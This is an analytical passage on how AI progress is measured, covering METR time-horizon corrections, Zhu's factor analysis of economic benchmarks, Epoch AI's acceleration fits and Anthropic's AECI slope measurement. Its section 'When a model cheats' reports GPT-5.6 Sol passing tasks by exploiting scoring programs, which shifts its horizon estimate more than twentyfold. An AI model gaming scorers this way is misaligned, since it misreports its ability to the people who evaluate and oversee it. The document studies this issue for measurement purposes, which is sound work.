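Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve fitting mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. For weak models, the error tended to make the horizon too short. When METR corrected the mistake, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons changed less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

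The correction flattens the trend because it lowers the end of the line more than the start. In the six-model reconstruction, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling time from 92 to 96 days. METR's published doubling times of 131 and 89 days predate the correction, so both are probably a little too short.

METR's analysis of the correction also covered debatable choices. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which can raise the 50% horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

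Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on unseen task families used the same steepness for all models. Errors in the task lengths also affect the horizons. METR estimates that 80% of the lengths researchers guessed are within a factor of four of the true value. Because of these errors, the longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates. Allowing for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%, though METR considers this range very uncertain.

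These changes mostly lower the estimates for the newest models, so they would flatten the trend too. METR notes that nearly all of the results stay within the published confidence intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours.

### A handful of long tasks

In the December 2025 essay *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel objected that too few tasks determined the scores of leading models. Only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which most of that year's best models scored. The Decoder mistakenly reported 14 as the size of the whole test, which had 170 tasks. Goel also argued that, because METR had published the topics of its tasks, a developer could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to.

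METR's later results partly support the concern about small numbers. About 15% of the tasks in the new suite are public. Without them, most models' 50% horizons change by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%.

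The charge of gaming has less support. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. But Goel's argument also covers training on similar tasks, which neither Anthropic's assurance nor METR's checks rule out.

Adding Opus 4.6 to the six-model reconstruction puts numbers on the uncertainty:

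| Horizon assigned to Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time, days (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 5.3 hours, lower end of the interval | 105 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes, private tasks only | 100 |
| 12 hours, main estimate | 93 |
| 66 hours, upper end of the interval | 76 |

Lee points out that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The Opus 4.6 estimate of 12 hours looks like a large jump compared with the long-run trend, but it is not an acceleration beyond the pace since 2024, because the line through the six earlier models predicts about 13 hours for a model released when Opus 4.6 was.

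Adding more long tasks narrows the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the new one. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the suite soon had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Only five tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon to be "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

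METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and gives no precise estimates in that range. Anyone fitting a trend must then either leave out the strongest model or enter its horizon as 16 hours. If its true horizon is much longer, either choice can make progress look slower than it was.

### The same method in other domains

METR has also estimated time horizons from benchmarks in other fields, again fitting only models that set a record. Across nine benchmarks, the median doubling time was about four months, ranging from 2.5 to 17 months. The horizon grows about 28-fold in a year at the fastest of these rates and about 60% at the slowest.

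The study supports the claim that exponential growth is not limited to METR's software tasks, but it gives much weaker support for any particular rate. The median doubling time of four months resembles METR's result since 2023, but a benchmark from a different field could easily have a doubling time several times as long. METR also expects the horizons themselves to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so one model can have a horizon of hours in one field and minutes in another.

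Fitting only record-setting models also means that each field's trend line may be based on a different set of models. If one developer specialises in mathematics and another in operating computers, the lines for those fields follow different companies, and there may be no single series of models that improved at the median rate.

### When a model cheats

METR scores its tasks automatically, and a model can sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary.

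In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure would normally give the lowest estimate, but the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the run leaves less data, especially on hard tasks if models cheat most on those.

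The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's rate since 2024. The March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 never differed by more than a factor of 1.6, so merging or separating them could not change the apparent state of the art by nearly as much.

The scoring also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol enters the trend. At 11.3 hours, it falls below Opus 4.6, so a frontier fit excludes it. The reconstruction then has seven models, and the doubling time stays at 93 days. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shortens the doubling time to 86 days if the model is scored at 71 hours, and to 76 days if it is scored at 270 hours.

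### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on public models' ability to do work that could speed up AI research. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

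The doubling time in METR's original plot was seven months, not the four months given in the summary. Four months is closer to the doubling time from the later fit that starts in 2023.

Progress was harder to establish on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers grade the evaluations. Opus 5.5 and other new models were rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

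Grades like these have no natural unit of time, so METR cannot simply add them to its time-horizon series. They also depend on who assigns them and how high a standard those people set. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI reported a similar gap in the same week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

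## A test on economic benchmarks whose result depends on the unit

Some leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which test models on work resembling paid professional tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether these benchmarks measure a separate ability or the same general ability as academic tests. Zhu set numerical thresholds for the answers before analysing the data. One result misses its threshold when each configuration counts as a data point, but passes when each base model counts as one.

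The data come from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a base model at one reasoning or effort setting. Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same testing software, so scores are comparable across developers. Zhu kept 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks that had enough results. The main tests use the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

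Four of the 12 benchmarks are economic. GDPval rates models through pairwise comparisons of their work on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line work, τ²-Bench tests the use of software tools, and τ³-Banking tests multi-step banking work. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

### How the factor analysis works

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs. Factor analysis tries to explain such correlations with a few unobserved quantities called factors. Zhu first rescaled every benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the version with three factors, a model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* is

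z_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + λ_j3 f_3 + ε_j

- f_1, f_2 and f_3 are the model's values on the three factors.
- λ_j1, λ_j2 and λ_j3 are loadings, which measure how strongly benchmark j depends on each factor.
- ε_j is the part of the score that benchmark j shares with no other benchmark, including noise. Principal component analysis does not separate this part out.

When the factors are uncorrelated, a squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that a factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means the factor accounts for 81% of the variance. Across the 12 benchmarks, the squared loadings add up to 7.79 for the first factor, 2.34 for the second and 0.32 for the third. The total, 10.45 out of a possible 12, is the common variance. The first factor accounts for 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%, of it.

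Zhu's rule for choosing the number of factors compares the data with random numbers. It keeps only one factor, because only the strongest pattern in the scores exceeds what chance would produce. With one factor, the first factor's share is 100% by definition, so Zhu calculated the share from a three-factor version instead. No selection rule supported that version, and Zhu reported using it as a departure from the plan.

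### The thresholds and the release-date result

| Question | Threshold | Result for 96 configurations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one factor dominate? | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Pass |
| Does that factor follow release date? | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505 | Pass |
| Does adjusting for date reduce its share? | A drop of at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Fail |
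| Do the economic benchmarks form their own factor? | A retained factor on which all four load at least 0.40 and more than on other factors | No such factor | Fail |
| Do several factors predict economic scores better than one index? | An interval above zero and gains on most of the four benchmarks | Interval above zero, gains on all four | Pass |

Like the first component in Krakauer's analysis, this factor could be strong partly because later models do better on everything. To find out how much, Zhu fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time, subtracted it and repeated the factor analysis on what remained. After this adjustment, a model from July 2026 counts as strong only if it beats the trend for that date. The first factor's share would fall sharply if it were only a shared time trend and stay the same if it were unrelated to date.

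The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu also measured the drop on two other sets of rows:

| Rows in the analysis | Drop in the first factor's share | Reaches 15 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | 14.9 points | No |
| 89 base models | 24.1 points | Yes |
| 58 models with known training compute | 16.5 points | Yes |

Adjusting the 58 models for both date and compute gives a drop of only 9.3 points. Zhu takes this to mean that compute adds little once date is accounted for. The date adjustment removes real progress along with any other effect of time, so a large drop would not show that the general factor is an illusion.

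The difference between 14.9 and 15 points is negligible, and the threshold has a weak basis. Zhu set it after reading Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which analysed 4,395 open models and adjusted their scores for model size. The adjustment lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, but Zhu believed it had cut the leading factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu disclosed the mistake and left the threshold at 15 points, which was better than moving it after seeing the result.

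The evidence that Zhu set the thresholds before capturing the leaderboard is reasonable but not strong. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before the capture, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards.

### One model entered five times

Suppose four models take two tests:

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 |

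The correlation between the tests is zero. Suppose model D has five effort settings, all with the same scores, and each gets its own row. The table then has eight rows, and both tests average 55. The products of the paired deviations add up to 200, and the squared deviations add up to 600 for each test, so the correlation is 200/600, or 0.33. If A had five rows instead of D, the correlation would be −0.33.

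Neither table adds any information to the original four rows. Factor analysis works from correlations, so repeated rows can make a shared factor look stronger or weaker, depending on which model's rows are repeated. D has five of the eight rows, which gives it 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. All five rows also have the same release date, so D has more influence over the date adjustment.

Real settings of one model differ somewhat, so their rows are not exact copies. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. It is 1 if rows from the same model are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than rows from different models. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent rows that would estimate an average equally precisely. If model *i* has *mᵢ* rows, it is

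n_eff = (Σ mᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ(1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ)

In the example, the effective sample size depends on ρ as follows:

| ρ | D's five rows alone | All eight rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

When D's rows are identical, the eight rows are worth less than the original four, because the average now depends mostly on one model.

If every model has the same number of rows, *m*, the formula reduces to the row count divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Statisticians call this divisor the design effect. Even a low correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of groups of 25 with a ρ of 0.1, where the effective sample is 29% of the row count.

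*The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured the problem in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. The study had 8,830 responses but only 350 different prompts, reused across models and conditions. The ρ between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, which reduced the effective sample to about 1,716. The reported confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, but the direction of every main effect stayed the same after accounting for the repeated prompts.

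### Why removing seven rows changed so much

Zhu's reduction from 96 configurations to 89 base models removes only seven rows. If seven models had two identical rows each, the 96 rows would carry about as much information as 84 independent rows. That loss is too small to explain why the first factor's share, before any date adjustment, rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

The share seems unstable for these data. Keeping all 96 rows but using rank correlations raises it to 94.5%, and applying a logit transformation to the accuracy scores raises it to 91.8%. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine the direction of the leading factor.

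A rough calculation supports this explanation. The strongest pattern across the benchmarks accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, and the three factors together account for 10.45. A factor aligned with that pattern would therefore account for about 90% of the common variance. The 74.5% figure may come partly from how the fitting method divided the common variance between the first two factors. Removing a few rows could change that division, and so change the measured effect of release date.

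The change in the test's result is therefore a poor measure of how much repeated configurations usually matter. But it shows that a result near a threshold can depend on a few rows, and the grouping rule determines whether those rows are in the data.

### Reducing, weighting and resampling

The simplest remedy is to keep one row per base model. This gives every model equal weight, but requires a rule for choosing the row. Zhu planned to use the "best default configuration" and took this to be the row with the highest Intelligence Index. This resembles Epoch's practice of keeping only the best setting, except that all of a model's scores come from the same configuration. Dropping the other rows makes it impossible to test whether extra thinking helps more on science questions than on banking tasks.

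Reducing the data to base models does not make the remaining rows fully independent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats models fine-tuned from the same base as dependent, even when different organisations trained them. Models without a common base can also make similar mistakes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the answers of five language models carried about as much information as those of 1.6 independent models.

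Weighting keeps all the rows but gives each of a model's *k* settings a weight of 1/*k*, so the model counts once in total. In the example, this returns the correlation to zero. Zhu used the same weights in the price index for models sold at several effort settings.

Like any average across settings, the result depends on which settings the leaderboard tested. Giving each model equal weight also ignores that five imperfectly correlated rows contain more information than one. The most precise estimate of an average gives a model with *m* rows a total weight proportional to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a model's rows. If ρ is 0.5, a model with five rows gets about 1.7 times the weight of a model with one. However, ρ is hard to estimate when few models have several settings.

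Weights alone do not correct the confidence interval if the calculation still treats the rows as independent. Resampling by model does:

1. List the base models.
2. Draw the same number of models from the list at random, allowing repeats.
3. Include all rows of each model drawn, twice if it was drawn twice.
4. Repeat the full analysis on these rows.
5. Do this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

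Resampling whole models keeps each model's settings together, so they no longer count as independent evidence. But it leaves the original estimate unchanged, so Zhu's drop would still be 14.9 points, and models with more settings would still influence it more. Combining weights with resampling addresses both problems, although the interval becomes unreliable when there are few models.

The resampling unit is also a choice. For the price index, Zhu resampled endpoints, each of which is one model's listing on one provider's channel. The data had 701 endpoints for 500 models, and resampling by endpoint treated two providers' listings of the same model as independent.

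### Zhu's choice of unit

The plan included an analysis with one row per base model, but Zhu made configurations the primary unit and reported the base-model results as a robustness check. Zhu defends this choice as more conservative because configurations give a smaller first factor and a smaller drop after date adjustment.

The choice of unit did not favour Zhu's hypothesis, since it changed the test result from a pass to a failure. But nobody could know which unit would give the smaller drop without calculating both. Which unit is conservative also depends on the claim. The 14.9-point result is more convenient for someone arguing that the benchmarks measure a general ability unrelated to release date.

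The research question is a better basis for choosing a unit. Zhu studied how abilities vary from one model to another, so base models are a suitable unit, but configurations would suit a study of how effort settings change a model's strengths.

The prediction test gave almost the same result whether the unit was a configuration or a base model. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11, using either a single average or three factors. With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that limits large coefficients, the three factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for the average. They also reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 for configurations (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) and by 0.038 for base models (0.020 to 0.056). The gain in the base-model test can't have come from having one setting of a model in the training data and another in the test data.

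The prediction result depended on the statistical method instead. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, three factors predicted worse than the single average on all four economic benchmarks. Those methods also had larger errors than ridge regression, so Zhu gave them less weight.

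## Three Epoch estimates of whether progress sped up

Fitting one straight line to the frontier assumes a constant rate of progress. Epoch AI has checked this assumption three times: with data up to December 2025, in an April 2026 report, and with data up to September 2026. Each time, it found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. The estimated size and date of the change depend on which models count as the frontier and whether they form one series or two.

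### One line with a bend

In its first analysis, Epoch AI looked for a date when the slope of its index changed. The index normally leaves out models from before 2023 because few benchmark scores exist for them. Epoch extended the data back to December 2021 by accepting older models with only three scores instead of four. All the models at the frontier still had at least four. Refitting the index with the extra data barely changed the ranking. Claude 3 Haiku moved the furthest, from 97th to 102nd.

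A running maximum reduced the 149 models to 17 frontier points, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104.03 to Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99. Epoch then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

- t is the release date and y is the index score.
- τ is the breakpoint.
- b is the slope before the breakpoint, and b + c is the slope after it.

The last term is zero before the breakpoint and grows steadily after it, so the line bends without jumping. The search for the best breakpoint has four steps:

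1. Choose 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the frontier dates.
2. For each candidate, find a, b and c by ordinary least squares.
3. Add up the squared vertical distances between the points and the fitted line.
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest sum.

The best candidate for the date when progress sped up was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as steep. A single line through the same 17 data points rises by 10.9 points a year. Epoch also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024.

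### Is the bend worth two extra parameters?

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, test whether the improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameters. If *n* is the number of points, *k* the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared distances, then

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

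Lower AIC and BIC values are better. Epoch counts two parameters for the straight line and four for the bent one, including the breakpoint. In the next table, the AIC and BIC values for these two models come from Epoch AI, and the other figures are calculated from its published scores.

| Model | k | RSS | AIC | BIC | AIC with small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 49.6 |
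| Quadratic curve | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Two segments | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

An AIC difference of 5.2 gives an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5, in favour of the bend. The BIC difference gives a ratio of 5.7. The small number of points weakens this evidence. A standard correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC and lowers the first ratio to about 4. The search also tried thousands of breakpoints, so counting the chosen date as a single ordinary parameter probably understates the model's flexibility.

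Epoch acknowledges that it did not compare the bend with smooth exponential growth. This omission matters because the bend has an evidence ratio of only about 1.6 over a different smooth curve, the quadratic in the table, after the small-sample correction. The 17 points are much better evidence that progress sped up than that the change was sudden.

Epoch used resampling to check how stable the result was. In 2,000 resamples of the frontier points, the bent line beat the straight one on AIC 90% of the time and on BIC about 80% of the time. Epoch then resampled the full dataset, found a new frontier each time and refitted the two segments:

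| Quantity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the breakpoint | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Slope after the breakpoint | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Breakpoint | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

Each resample draws 149 models at random, with repeats, so any given model, including GPT-4, is missing from about 37% of the resamples. This helps explain why the interval for the breakpoint is 17 months wide.

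The slope before the breakpoint depends heavily on the oldest models. Four of the six frontier points in that period are Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5, which came out between December 2021 and March 2022. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 93.9 to 127.2, which includes GPT-4's score. Epoch reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 data. With the published scores and the same breakpoint, the slopes without these four models are 2.7 points a year before the breakpoint and 16.2 after it. Progress still speeds up, but by a factor of six instead of 1.85.

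The early date given to Gemini 1.5 Pro has much less effect. If its best score is dated to September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces it on the frontier. The best breakpoint then moves to about 13 May 2024, with slopes of 8.2 points a year before it and 16.3 after.

### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested a wider set of curves, including smooth ones, on four measures of capability:

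- The ECI, extended back to March 2022 with an earlier result for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the newer task suite.
- A mathematics index built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from MathArena, a site that tests models on competition problems.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, the second version of the machine-learning benchmark.

The mathematics index applies the ECI's formula to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, so each question has its own difficulty and steepness. Epoch scaled the results with the same two anchor models as the ECI.

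Epoch adjusted the WeirdML V2 scores because a model can score above zero by guessing and cannot reach 100% on some questions. It subtracted the guessing rate from the raw score, then divided the result by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate. If guessing gives 20% and the maximum is 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes (55 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 50%.

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, with *t* as the number of years since the first observation:

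| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A possible jump and a new rate for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One straight line or a line with one bend, chosen by BIC | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly increasing rate |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily increasing rate |
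| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Increasing rate, controlled by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rate that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit as t approaches t₀ |

For the logarithm of METR's horizons, the straight line means a constant doubling time and the exponential curve means one that keeps shrinking.

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error on later releases. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. The main measure was the error over the next six months, a period Epoch had chosen in advance. It also repeated the comparison after removing single observations or blocks of data, to see whether a different curve would predict best.

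The reasoning split gave the best overall predictions on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The conclusion held in all four forms of the data, including one limited to the main numbered releases.

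The test gives the reasoning split one advantage, because Epoch separated the two kinds of model after the change had happened. Someone forecasting in August 2024 would not have known that a new kind was about to appear. The split is therefore better supported as a description of the past than as a method of forecasting.

FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index, so agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no benchmarks. All three measures also lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

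### Why WeirdML V2 showed no change

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's restrictions may explain this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, while recent reinforcement learning has focused on other kinds of work. If this is right, the speed-up came partly from training models for particular conditions and does not carry over to every technical task.

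The other possibility is that the data cover too little time. They include only about one year before reasoning models appeared, so the earlier rate of progress is hard to estimate and the test could miss a real acceleration. Running more models from 2023 on the benchmark would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI applied the split to the current index, leaving out models from before 2023. The slopes, given earlier, were 14 points a year for the 13 record-setting reasoning models and 6 points a year for the 10 non-reasoning ones.

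Epoch assigned models to the two series using a cut-off date and a list of exceptions. Models up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, count as non-reasoning, except for o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All later models count as reasoning.

Classifying a model as a reasoning model is a grouping decision, and it doesn't always match how the model works. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-235B, which scored 144.77 and 139.03. Both count as reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a single entry, which is in the reasoning series even though its extended thinking is optional.

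Non-reasoning models mislabelled as reasoning models don't affect the reasoning line if they score below its frontier, but leaving them out of the non-reasoning series can change that series' slope. Kimi K2 scored 140.58 in July 2025, four months before Moonshot released a separate Thinking version. Counting it as non-reasoning would extend the non-reasoning series and raise its slope from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year.

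The two series also overlap for more than five months, from the release of o1-mini on 12 September 2024 to the release of GPT-4.5. Five of the ten non-reasoning records fall in this period. None of those five was a record for the whole index, because o1-mini or o1 already scored higher. They count as frontier points only because Epoch gave non-reasoning models a separate frontier.

Those five models have a large effect on the comparison. If the non-reasoning series stopped when o1-mini came out, it would have five records, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a slope of 2.3 points a year. Reasoning models would then appear to have improved six times as fast. If only GPT-4 is left out, the other nine non-reasoning records have a slope of 10.8 points a year, as calculated earlier, and the speed-up falls to a factor of 1.3.

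The full series is reasonable for comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models, since it follows non-reasoning models for as long as developers released them at the frontier. It is less suitable for estimating how fast AI would have improved without reasoning models, because developers might then have put more effort into the older approach.

### Why the estimates differ

| | First analysis | April 2026 report | September 2026 analysis |
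|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ECI, December 2021 to December 2025 | Four measures, mostly from 2023 onward | ECI, 2023 to 1 September 2026 |
| Points fitted | One frontier of 17 models | Frontier models, named releases and two daily series | Two frontiers, of 13 and 10 models |
| Preferred fit | Two segments that meet | Two separate lines on three measures | Two separate lines |
| Time of the change | 8 April 2024 | First reasoning models | First reasoning models |
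| Speed-up | 1.85 times | About 2 to 3 times | 2.2 times (arithmetic) |

The April 2024 breakpoint comes five months before the first reasoning models, and even the upper end of its interval, 19 August 2024, precedes them. One explanation is that the two segments have to meet. If scores jump in September 2024, a connected line fits best when it steepens before the jump. Epoch AI's September analysis fits separate lines that don't have to meet. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points.

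The steeper segment in the first analysis begins before o1-mini, so its slope of 15.5 points a year includes the jump. A separate line through the eight reasoning models on that frontier, from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, rises by 13.5 points a year. With the same grouping, the last analysis gives a slightly higher rate of 14 points a year, so the drop from 15.5 to 14 does not mean that progress slowed.

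Across these comparisons, the index rises faster after reasoning models appear than in the period that begins with GPT-4, even when the start date, the index data or the curve is changed. The size of the speed-up is much less certain because it depends on the slope before 2024. GPT-4 led for almost a year, so few other models set records in that time. Including older models or later non-reasoning ones can make the earlier slope several times steeper.

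### A new method can give a temporary gain

None of these fits shows that the faster rate will last. Developers could at first increase spending on reinforcement learning for reasoning quickly because it used a small share of their budgets. Once it takes up a large share, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning adds 5 index points. A developer starts by spending 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning and increases that spending tenfold each year, while the total budget triples. Reinforcement learning then adds 5 points a year until it takes up the whole budget, after just under four years. From then on, spending on it can only triple each year, and the gain falls to 5 × log₁₀ 3, or about 2.4 points a year. The gains in the first three years would follow a straight line, with no sign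 of the later slowdown.

So far, the index shows no such slowdown among record-setting reasoning models. The record rose by an average of 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. This is evidence against a gain that faded within the first 21 months, but the gain in the example above would not have faded by then.

A temporary gain can also make the smooth curves overestimate later progress. Exponential, quadratic and hyperbolic curves may fit the period when a new method is spreading, but they all keep getting steeper afterward. The reasoning split instead assumes the new rate is constant. More data from the same series will help distinguish these possibilities, unless another new method arrives first.

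### The newest scores and the fitted line

Epoch AI extended its reasoning line to January 2027 and added a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. The interval combines uncertainty about the index scores with the usual scatter of models around the line. In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 still held the record at 162.48 after 84 days, while the line had reached 165.2. Such gaps are normal between records, because the line tracks the scores of record-setting models on the day they take the lead, while the best available score stays flat until the next record.

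OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch's line gives 168.2 for that date, with an interval of 164.6 to 174.3. Reports that Epoch scored the model at 174 are unconfirmed. If the figure is right, the model is 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend, and just inside the interval. All 13 records used in the fit are within 2.2 points of the line.

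A score of 174 would therefore be unusually high, but one model would be weak evidence of another change in the slope. The score would also come from a later refit than the line did, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the two anchor values as it adds models and benchmarks. Testing for a new acceleration would require adding the score to an updated table and refitting the whole frontier.

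## Released and unreleased models in Anthropic's slope measurement

Anthropic fits a trend line to its own models to help check whether they have reached a safety threshold. The threshold, for automated AI research and development (AI R&D), is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. It requires that AI has doubled the speed of progress, so that two years of progress now take one. At that speed, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone had prepared for them. The slope of the trend line is evidence of how fast progress is, but not of whether AI caused the speedup.

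Anthropic introduced the measurement in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, mainly because its staff used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. The slope was supporting evidence. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

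### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The AECI applies the ECI's formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only weakly linked. Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

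The AECI scores each configuration of a model separately, as Epoch's original index did. Anthropic uses each model's highest-scoring configuration to estimate the trend. All of a model's results therefore come from one configuration, unlike in Epoch's current index.

Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain. To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on individual tests, but it would not reveal a bias that most of the internal tests share, such as a concentration on skills that Anthropic trains for. Anthropic used the benchmarks it already tracked regularly, and it considers the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

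### The slope ratio and its breakpoint

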